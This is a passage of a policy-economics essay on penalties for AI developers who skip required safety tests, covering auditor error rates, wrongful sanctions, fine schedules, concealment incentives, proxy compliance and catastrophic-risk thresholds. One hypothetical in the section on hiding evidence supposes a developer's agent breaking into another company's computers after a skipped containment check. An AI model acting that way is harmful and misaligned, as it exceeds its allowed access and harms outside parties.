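Prosecutors became wary of convicting large companies and instead gave many of them deferred prosecution agreements, under which the government eventually drops the charges if the company pays and reforms. Markoff (2012) argues in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* that this caution was misplaced, because no publicly traded company failed as a result of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, he found 51 that were convicted, and 36 of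 them were still in business and listed on the same exchange. But prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to collapse, so his findings don't show that convicting those companies would have been safe.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* reports that Samuel Buell, one of the Andersen prosecutors, considers audit firms exceptionally vulnerable because they sell their reputation for honesty. By that reasoning, a severe sanction is more likely to destroy an AI auditor than a frontier developer, whose customers mainly want a capable model.

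**Economic and political harm.** In 2012, the bank HSBC admitted breaking American laws against money laundering and dealing with sanctioned countries, and paid about $1.92 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a Republican staff report, concludes that Justice Department leaders overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared for the financial system. Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* quotes the concern that prosecution "could result in a global financial disaster". The staff also found that a British regulator's involvement appeared to influence the decision. Their report criticizes a Democratic administration, and the full committee never adopted it, but it draws on internal Treasury records.

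HSBC's guilt was clear, so stronger evidence would have made little difference. Better auditors can make an enforcer more confident that a developer violated the law and that a court will agree, but they can't reduce its fear of what the penalty would do to the economy.

### Developers that governments consider strategically important

Enforcers will probably worry least about wrongly punishing a developer when the violation is simple, such as a missing test, and most when the dispute is over what a model can do. They have reason to fear losing almost any large court case against a frontier developer, because these companies can afford excellent lawyers and have written many of their commitments in vague terms.

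How much enforcers fear destroying a company depends on the penalty and the company's finances. Google could pay a $1 billion fine, but a developer that relies on its next round of investment might not survive one. An order to withdraw a model would also disrupt the businesses that use the model, so enforcers may hesitate to issue one even against a company rich enough to survive the order.

Harsh penalties are probably most politically risky for national governments that see their developers as assets in a race with other countries. These governments may worry that a long suspension would let a foreign rival take the lead. The European Commission has less reason to protect American developers, but it has to consider how the US government would respond to a very large fine. A state attorney general may gain politically from suing an unpopular company, and Bonta's suit shows that at least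 one is willing to do so. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that strategic importance does not always protect a developer. A government may be reluctant to punish a strategically important company for skipping a test but still be ready to restrict it for reasons of national security.

### Making penalties easier to impose

Andreoni concludes that penalties should rise with the severity of the offense. Under graduated sanctions, an enforcer might charge $1 million for a late document, $150 million for a skipped test and much more for forging the results. It could then punish an ordinary violation without threatening the company's survival. The $150 million penalty would deter the developer that gains $92 million by skipping a test if the auditor is good, but not if it is middling. A cautious enforcer could also easily avoid imposing that penalty by describing a skipped test as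 a late document.

A fixed schedule of fines would limit that discretion over the amount. Publishing it in advance would also have prevented British Airways from objecting that the procedure was unpublished. But a schedule can't force an enforcer to find a violation. An enforcer who thinks the scheduled fine is excessive may find no violation, just as the Old Bailey's juries acquitted defendants. A fixed schedule therefore works best when enforcers are willing to impose its fines.

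Daily penalties make the first decision less drastic. At $1 million a day, a developer that finds its misfiled log after three days loses $3 million, so a mistaken accusation does limited harm. The effect on a guilty developer depends on when the penalty starts accruing. If it starts when the enforcer gives notice, the developer can launch its model, run the three-week test afterwards and pay $21 million, far less than its $92 million gain. If it starts at release and the auditor takes a year to discover the omission, the developer owes $365 million. That is enough to deter the violation under a good or middling auditor, but the enforcer may be reluctant to impose such a large penalty.

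Governments could also separate fact-finding from sentencing, so that a technical panel decides whether the developer ran the test and a different body sets the penalty. The Old Bailey evidence suggests that this would only partly work, since jurors there responded to punishments they were not supposed to consider. The penalty would have less influence on the panel if it answered a narrow question, such as whether a completed log exists for the exact version released. The panel could also publish its answer before anyone discussed the penalty. The second body might still be lenient with a strategically important developer, but the public would already know about the violation.

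## Who gains and who loses when penalties are harsh and enforcement makes mistakes

If a government's enforcers impose harsh penalties, some will fall by mistake on developers that complied. The public may still be better off, because skipping a test can risk far more harm than a fine causes. Whether it is depends on the combined effects on everyone, including customers, rivals and people who have never used an AI model. Economists have models of some of these effects, but none is fitted to data on AI developers. Economists can use them to show why a loss arises and what makes it larger, but not to estimate its size.

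### Adding up the gains and losses

For a rule that requires a safety test, the account looks like this:

Welfare = harm avoided − cost of complying − cost of enforcement − damage from wrongful sanctions − value of useful activity abandoned

Preventing harm mostly benefits people outside the AI developers. Complying burdens developers, largely by causing delays, and somebody has to pay for auditors, investigators and courts. Society also loses from over-deterrence, when developers fear sanctions so much that they give up activity worth more to society than the harm it risks. For example, fear of a large fine over a missing log might lead a developer to shelve a model that would have helped hospitals.

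*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) begins with the probability, size and form of sanctions, and adds errors and the cost of imposing fines as extensions. An analysis of frontier AI should include errors from the start, because even a good auditor may conclude that a developer skipped a test when the record was only misfiled.

A fine is neither a gain nor a loss to society as a whole, because it only transfers money. If a developer pays $100 million, its shareholders lose that amount and taxpayers gain it, so society loses only what the two sides spend on the case. A suspension, by contrast, destroys value. Suppose a wrongful four-week suspension costs a developer $30 million a week in lost business, or $120 million in all. If rivals pick up business worth $70 million to them, the industry still loses $50 million, and customers who wanted the suspended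 model lose too. Excluding the developer from a market for years would destroy much more.

A fine and a suspension that cost the developer the same amount should deter it equally, but society loses more from the suspension, which is a good reason to prefer fines where they are large enough to work. But a mistaken fine also does harm beyond the money that changes hands. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen 1995) lists the suffering of the people wrongly convicted, the risk borne by everyone who fears the same fate, the useful behavior they give up to avoid it, and the public's discomfort at knowing that some punishment is mistaken. For AI developers, the fear of mistaken punishment and the useful activity given up because of it probably matter most.

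### What a compliant developer can expect to pay

The smallest penalty that deters a risk-neutral developer is its gain from violating divided by the gap between the two sanction probabilities, or G/(qV − qC). A compliant developer pays that penalty with probability qC, so its expected burden is:

Burden = qC × G / (qV − qC)

The next table applies this to the three invented auditors from earlier, assuming a gain of $100 million. The last column assumes 20 major releases a year, all compliant.

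| Auditor | Penalty needed | Expected burden per compliant release | Wrongful sanctions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (qV 0.80, qC 0.02) | $128 million | $2.6 million | 0.4 |
| Middling (qV 0.50, qC 0.05) | $222 million | $11 million | 1 |
| Poor (qV 0.20, qC 0.10) | $1 billion | $100 million | 2 |

Compliant developers' expected loss from wrongful sanctions is 39 times as large under the poor auditor as under the good one, because the penalty is larger and they are more likely to incur it. Under the poor auditor, this loss is as large as what a developer would have gained by skipping a test.

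Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by qC shows what determines the burden:

Burden = G / (qV/qC − 1)

The expected burden on compliant developers depends only on the gain from violating and on how much more likely a violator is to be sanctioned than a compliant developer. A violator is 40 times as likely to be sanctioned under the good auditor, ten times as likely under the middling one and twice as likely under the poor one. Doubling the number of audits without improving them leaves this ratio unchanged, so it halves the penalty needed to deter violations but doesn't reduce the burden, while better auditing reduces both.

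The burden also rises with the gain from skipping a test. When a rival's launch raises that gain to $302 million, the burden is about $8 million, $34 million and $302 million under the three auditors.

If the penalty leads every developer to comply, any sanction still imposed is a mistake, so a regulator can't cite the fines it has collected as evidence that the penalty works.

These burdens are the lowest possible, because they assume the legislature knows the gain and sets exactly the right penalty. If every sanctioned developer paid a flat $1.4 billion, the burden would be $28 million under the good auditor, $70 million under the middling one and $140 million under the poor one.

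A developer will release a model only if it expects the release to earn more than the burden. With the poor auditor and the $1 billion penalty, it would abandon a compliant release expected to earn $60 million, and customers would lose any benefit from the model. Unlike Google, a developer with one product could not spread the risk over many products. The American state laws reduce this problem by fining only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

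### The right amount of auditing and the right penalty

Too much auditing can be harmful if its mistakes have serious consequences. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model this for lenders and other institutions that judge people on information those people can fake. For instance, a loan applicant might exaggerate her assets. The lender chooses how likely it is to catch a fake and how severely to punish one. Its checks also wrongly flag honest applicants, at a fixed fraction of the rate at which they catch fakes.

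Suppose that half of the applicants qualify for the loan and the loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Faking costs an unqualified applicant 0.4. Anyone the lender flags ends up 6 worse off than someone it accepts, and it flags honest applicants at 22 percent of the rate at which it catches fakes. If p is the chance of catching a fake, an unqualified applicant fakes as long as 1 − 0.4 − 6p is above zero, which means p below 0.10. An honest applicant applies as long as 1 − 0.22 × 6p is not negative, which means p up to about 0.76. The results, calculated from the paper's formulas, are:

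| Chance of catching a fake | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unqualified applicants fake | 50% |
| 9% | Unqualified applicants still fake | 54% |
| 10% | Nobody fakes | 99% |
| 75% | Nobody fakes, but the lender flags more honest applicants | 92% |
| 80% | Honest applicants stop applying | 50% |

The best amount of checking is the least that deters faking. Checking beyond that deters no one else and harms more applicants who are honest. In a more varied simulated population, the best level stood out less sharply. The chance of detection that best served the lender's own interest was about 0.80, close to the 0.75 or so that was best for society.

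Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also ask which penalty is best when deterrence stays the same. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so the lender can halve the chance of detection and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. This saves on inspections and halves the number of false accusations. But the researchers assume that the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If it grows with the square of the penalty, each false accusation does four times as much harm, and the total harm doubles.

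Society's best penalty is then a middling one, at which a further increase would add as much harm as it saved in other costs. If h is the share of honest applicants, r the ratio of false flags to true ones, c the cost of detection and k the weight given to harm from false accusations, this penalty is:

√(2 × (h × r + c) / (k × h × r))

With the values from one of the researchers' simulations (0.5, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.22), it comes to about 4.8. A lender that ignored the harm to falsely accused people would choose the largest penalty allowed, which was 8 in that simulation. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its superiors judged it only by how cheaply it prevented violations.

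The formula does not include the gain from faking. When that gain rises, society should catch more fakes rather than punish each one more harshly. For AI, this suggests responding to a race between developers with more auditing rather than larger fines, although auditors would need spare capacity.

The case for a moderate penalty depends heavily on the assumption that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the fine. This seems reasonable if a $1 billion fine would bankrupt a developer, since fining ten developers $100 million each might do less damage. For a company with plenty of cash, the harm may be roughly proportional to the fine, and then the best penalty in the model would be the largest one allowed. The model also assumes that applicants know their chance of detection, and its data are entirely synthetic.

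### When a middling penalty is the worst choice

Rasmusen reaches a different conclusion in a model where the chance of conviction is fixed and only the penalty and the care taken by courts can change. Society's total cost is the number of offenses multiplied by the cost per offense, which is the sum of the harm, the cost of false convictions and the cost of court care.

In his example, a small penalty deters casual offenders, a medium one deters few others, and a very large one deters nearly everyone. The best penalty then jumps as the offense becomes slightly more harmful. When each offense does 15 units of harm, the best penalty is 3.20. When it does 16, the best penalty is 21.91. His formulas also show who bears the cost on each side of the jump:

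| | Harm of 15, penalty of 3.20 | Harm of 16, penalty of 21.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of offenses | 66 | 4 |
| Total harm from offenses | 994 | 63 |
| Total cost of false convictions | 890 | 1,976 |
| Total cost of court care | 212 | 86 |
| Total cost to society | 2,096 | 2,125 |

The total hardly changes, but victims suffer 94 percent less harm and the harm from false convictions more than doubles. A legislature that looked only at the total would miss how much harm falls on innocent people.

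A penalty of 10 would be far worse than either, with a total cost of about 4,026 when each offense does 16 units of harm. It would impose large costs on innocent people and still leave most serious offenders undeterred. Fines on AI developers could have the same problem. A fine of $50 million is probably more than enough to prevent late paperwork, but too small to stop a developer that gains $92 million by skipping a test. Developers that comply would still risk being fined by mistake. This is another reason for graduated fines.

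Rasmusen invented the numbers to show that such a jump is possible, and says that whether one occurs depends on the offenders. His model is also too favorable to severe penalties in one respect that matters for AI. In the model, false convictions fall in proportion to offenses, because each one arises from an actual offense. But an AI auditor can report a violation that never took place, so wrongful sanctions may continue after violations have stopped.

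### Hiding evidence and reporting fewer incidents

A severe penalty also gives a developer more reason to hide evidence of a violation. Suppose a developer finds in its logs that one of its agents broke into another company's computers after staff skipped a required containment check. The fine is $100 million whether the developer reports the violation or an outsider discovers it, and the chance of outside discovery is 20 percent. Reporting costs the developer $100 million and silence costs $20 million on average, so silence saves an average of $80 million. If the fine were $1 billion, silence would save an average of $800 million.

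The government could make reporting worthwhile by charging $20 million or less to a developer that comes forward. This need not weaken deterrence, because a guaranteed fine of $20 million costs as much on average as a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine. The government would also learn of every incident the developer found, instead of one in five. Alternatively, it could add a penalty for concealment, which would have to be at least $400 million on top of the original fine. A penalty that large would bring back the problem of wrongful sanctions, since a developer punished for concealment might not have known about the incident.

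A developer that fears a fine for incidents may not search its records at all. A duty to keep and review logs would address this more directly than a larger fine, and an auditor could check that the reviews took place.

Developers can also comply with the visible part of a rule and do little about the danger it is meant to reduce. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI company that sells a system to another business. The company decides how open the system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Buyers insist on a minimum level of openness. Anything more costs the company money and creates evidence that an enforcer could use against it, so it provides exactly the minimum. It spends on prevention only to the extent that it expects evidence of harm to emerge. Its documents are in order but much of the harm continues, which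 Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

In one numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.60 without any prevention, and society would be best off if the company eliminated it. When the buyer can't easily switch to another supplier, it hardly monitors the system, and the probability falls only to 0.37. Easier switching reduces the probability to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

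In the same equations, doubling the penalty while the buyer is still locked in also lowers the probability of harm, to about 0.19. But the company remains only as open as it has to be. Independent audits still work because the company does not control the evidence they produce. These results probably overstate the benefit of large penalties, because in the model the company can be less open but can't forge or destroy evidence.

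Burnat and Davidson model the pressure from incident reporting as the sanction a report can bring multiplied by the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form. If the sanction is $100 million and 30 percent of incidents get through, the company expects to lose $30 million per incident. If the government doubled the sanction to $200 million and companies responded by reporting only 10 percent of incidents, the expected loss would fall to $20 million. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI developers' reporting responds to penalties, so it is unknown whether a larger sanction is likely to reduce the expected loss in this way.

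### Leaving a voluntary regime

A developer can also avoid penalties under a voluntary regime by not joining it. California does not require developers to hire an IVO, for example, and no company had to sign the White House accord. If a government or industry body added penalties to a voluntary regime, a developer would join only if it expected to gain more from membership than it would lose from wrongful sanctions.

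Let N be the value of membership after the cost of complying, including customers' trust and any protection in court. A compliant member expects to lose qC × F to wrongful sanctions, so it joins only if N is at least that much. This sets an upper limit on the penalty, while the compliance condition still sets a lower one:

G / (qV − qC) ≤ F ≤ N / qC

With a gain from violating of $100 million and a net membership value of $20 million, the limits are:

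| Auditor | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which developers join |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $128 million | $1 billion |
| Middling | $222 million | $400 million |
| Poor | $1 billion | $200 million |

Under the poor auditor, no penalty works, because any fine large enough to deter cheating drives honest developers away. A workable penalty exists only if membership is worth at least as much as the burden on a compliant developer. That burden is $2.6 million under the good auditor and $100 million under the poor one. Better detection and fewer false accusations both widen the range of workable penalties, whereas a larger fine cannot deter cheating without making membership less attractive.

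One departure could cause others if the benefit of joining comes partly from rivals accepting the same restraint. Suppose there are five members, and each gains $5 million for every other member. With a middling auditor and a fine of $350 million, each expects to lose $17.5 million to wrongful sanctions. All five stay, because membership brings each of them $20 million. If one leaves for an unrelated reason, membership brings the other four only $15 million each, and they leave too.

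Even under a compulsory law, a developer can stop selling in the jurisdiction. It is unlikely to give up a market as large as the European Union over an expected burden of a few million dollars. Developers would be more likely to leave a small country or a single state with a harsh law and poor auditors.

### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

A severe penalty also can't compensate for a low standard. Many AI products pass through two companies, a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a low safety requirement for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. By "weak" they mean that the standard is low, and they assume the penalty is strict enough that nobody falls short of it.

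In the simplest version, the developer first invests in safety and the specialist then adds to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The next table uses the paper's formulas for an equal split of the revenue, with revenue and costs scaled to 1:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
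|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two companies were already achieving 0.50, and the minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe. Because the developer can now count on the specialist to reach 0.40 without help, it stops investing in safety and still keeps its half of the revenue. The specialist loses most of its profit.

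Requiring both companies to invest more makes the product safer and both companies richer. Without the rule, each would want the other to invest more but could not hold it to a promise to do so. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. It also means compliance is not always a net cost to the companies.

The American state laws place their duties on frontier developers, so they do not create the exact situation that backfires in the model. A similar problem could arise if a government relied mainly on AI's business users to keep it safe.

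### Fines and the adoption of AI

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this backfiring effect. In his model of one language model provider and several competing businesses that use its model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the businesses never reduces total investment in safety. He attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. His model describes in more detail how the businesses compete and how they bargain with the provider over its fee.

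In Tsoy's model, raising fines reduces accidents but also makes AI less profitable to use. Suppose that businesses using AI do their own safety training, and that doubling the training data halves the number of accidents. If larger fines make each accident four times as costly, his formula implies that a business doubles its safety training and has half as many accidents, but its combined spending on accidents and prevention also doubles. The lower profits might slow AI adoption. If a standard is too strict, businesses may decline to use the AI model or its provider may leave the market.

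Slower adoption is a loss only if the abandoned uses were worth more than the harm they risked. Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't show whether they were, because it includes consumers' benefits and companies' profits but not the harm accidents do to consumers. He also assumes perfect enforcement, so no compliant company is fined in his model.

Subsidies for safety training would raise investment and profits, but taxpayers would have to fund them. They suit the problem Tsoy describes, in which the provider invests too little because the businesses that benefit do not fully pay it for investing. They would be a poor way to prevent skipped tests, since a developer could take the money and still skip a test when a rival was about to launch.

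### When severe penalties are worth their cost

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, which provide the best argument for severe penalties. As the possible harm to outsiders grows, over-deterrence matters less by comparison. Adding that harm to Bova's model also reduced his worries about over-regulation.

Suppose each test costs $100 million, mostly through delay, and each audit costs $1 million. Suppose also that the penalty is exclusion from a market, so the whole burden on compliant developers is a loss to society. The rule is worthwhile if each test prevents an expected harm of at least about $104 million under the good auditor, $112 million under the middling one, or $201 million under the poor one. If the penalty were a fine, the threshold would be close to $101 million under all three, plus legal costs and the other costs of mistakes.

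A pandemic could do far more harm than this. Weil's figure for COVID-19 is $16 trillion. If skipping a biological-weapons test raised the chance of a catastrophe that size by more than about one in 80,000, the rule would be worthwhile even under the poor auditor. If the increase were one in 10,000, the expected harm avoided would be $1.6 billion per release, and a wrongful burden of $100 million would seem tolerable. If it were one in a million, the expected harm avoided would be only $16 million, less than the cost of the test. Nobody knows the true probability, and much of the disagreement about severe penalties is about how large it is.

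A harsh penalty also protects against the fine being too low when the gain from skipping a test rises. With the middling auditor, a fine of $222 million deters a developer that gains $100 million by skipping the test, but if a race raises that gain to $302 million, the fine must be $671 million. Keeping the fine at $671 million all the time would raise the burden on a compliant developer in an ordinary year from $11 million to $34 million per release. If a test skipped during a race carries an expected harm of $1.6 billion, the extra $23 million is small by comparison.

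This argument supports a severe penalty for skipping the test much more than it supports one for causing a catastrophe. A penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late and might exceed what the developer could pay. A developer in a race may also ignore a fine that depends on an event it considers very unlikely. The penalty therefore has to apply to the violation itself, whether or not harm results, and an auditor has to find the violation early enough for somebody to act on it.

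A temporary hold on the release can prevent the harm even when the threat of a fine has failed. It destroys value, as any delay does, but it is easier to reverse than a bankruptcy. Suppose that wrongly holding a compliant developer's model for three weeks costs the developer and its customers $180 million, and that releasing an untested one carries an expected harm of $1.6 billion. If x is the probability that the developer skipped the test, holding the model is worthwhile when:

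x × $1.6 billion > (1 − x) × $180 million

This is true whenever x is above about 10 percent. The cautious enforcer in the earlier example needed a probability of 91 percent to impose a $1 billion fine. An enforcer with little evidence beyond a missing log could therefore reasonably hold the release, but not yet impose the fine. The hold would give the developer time to find the log, or to run the test if there was no log. But if the poor auditor's false accusations led to two such holds a year, the holds would cost about $360 million, which is another reason to improve the auditor.
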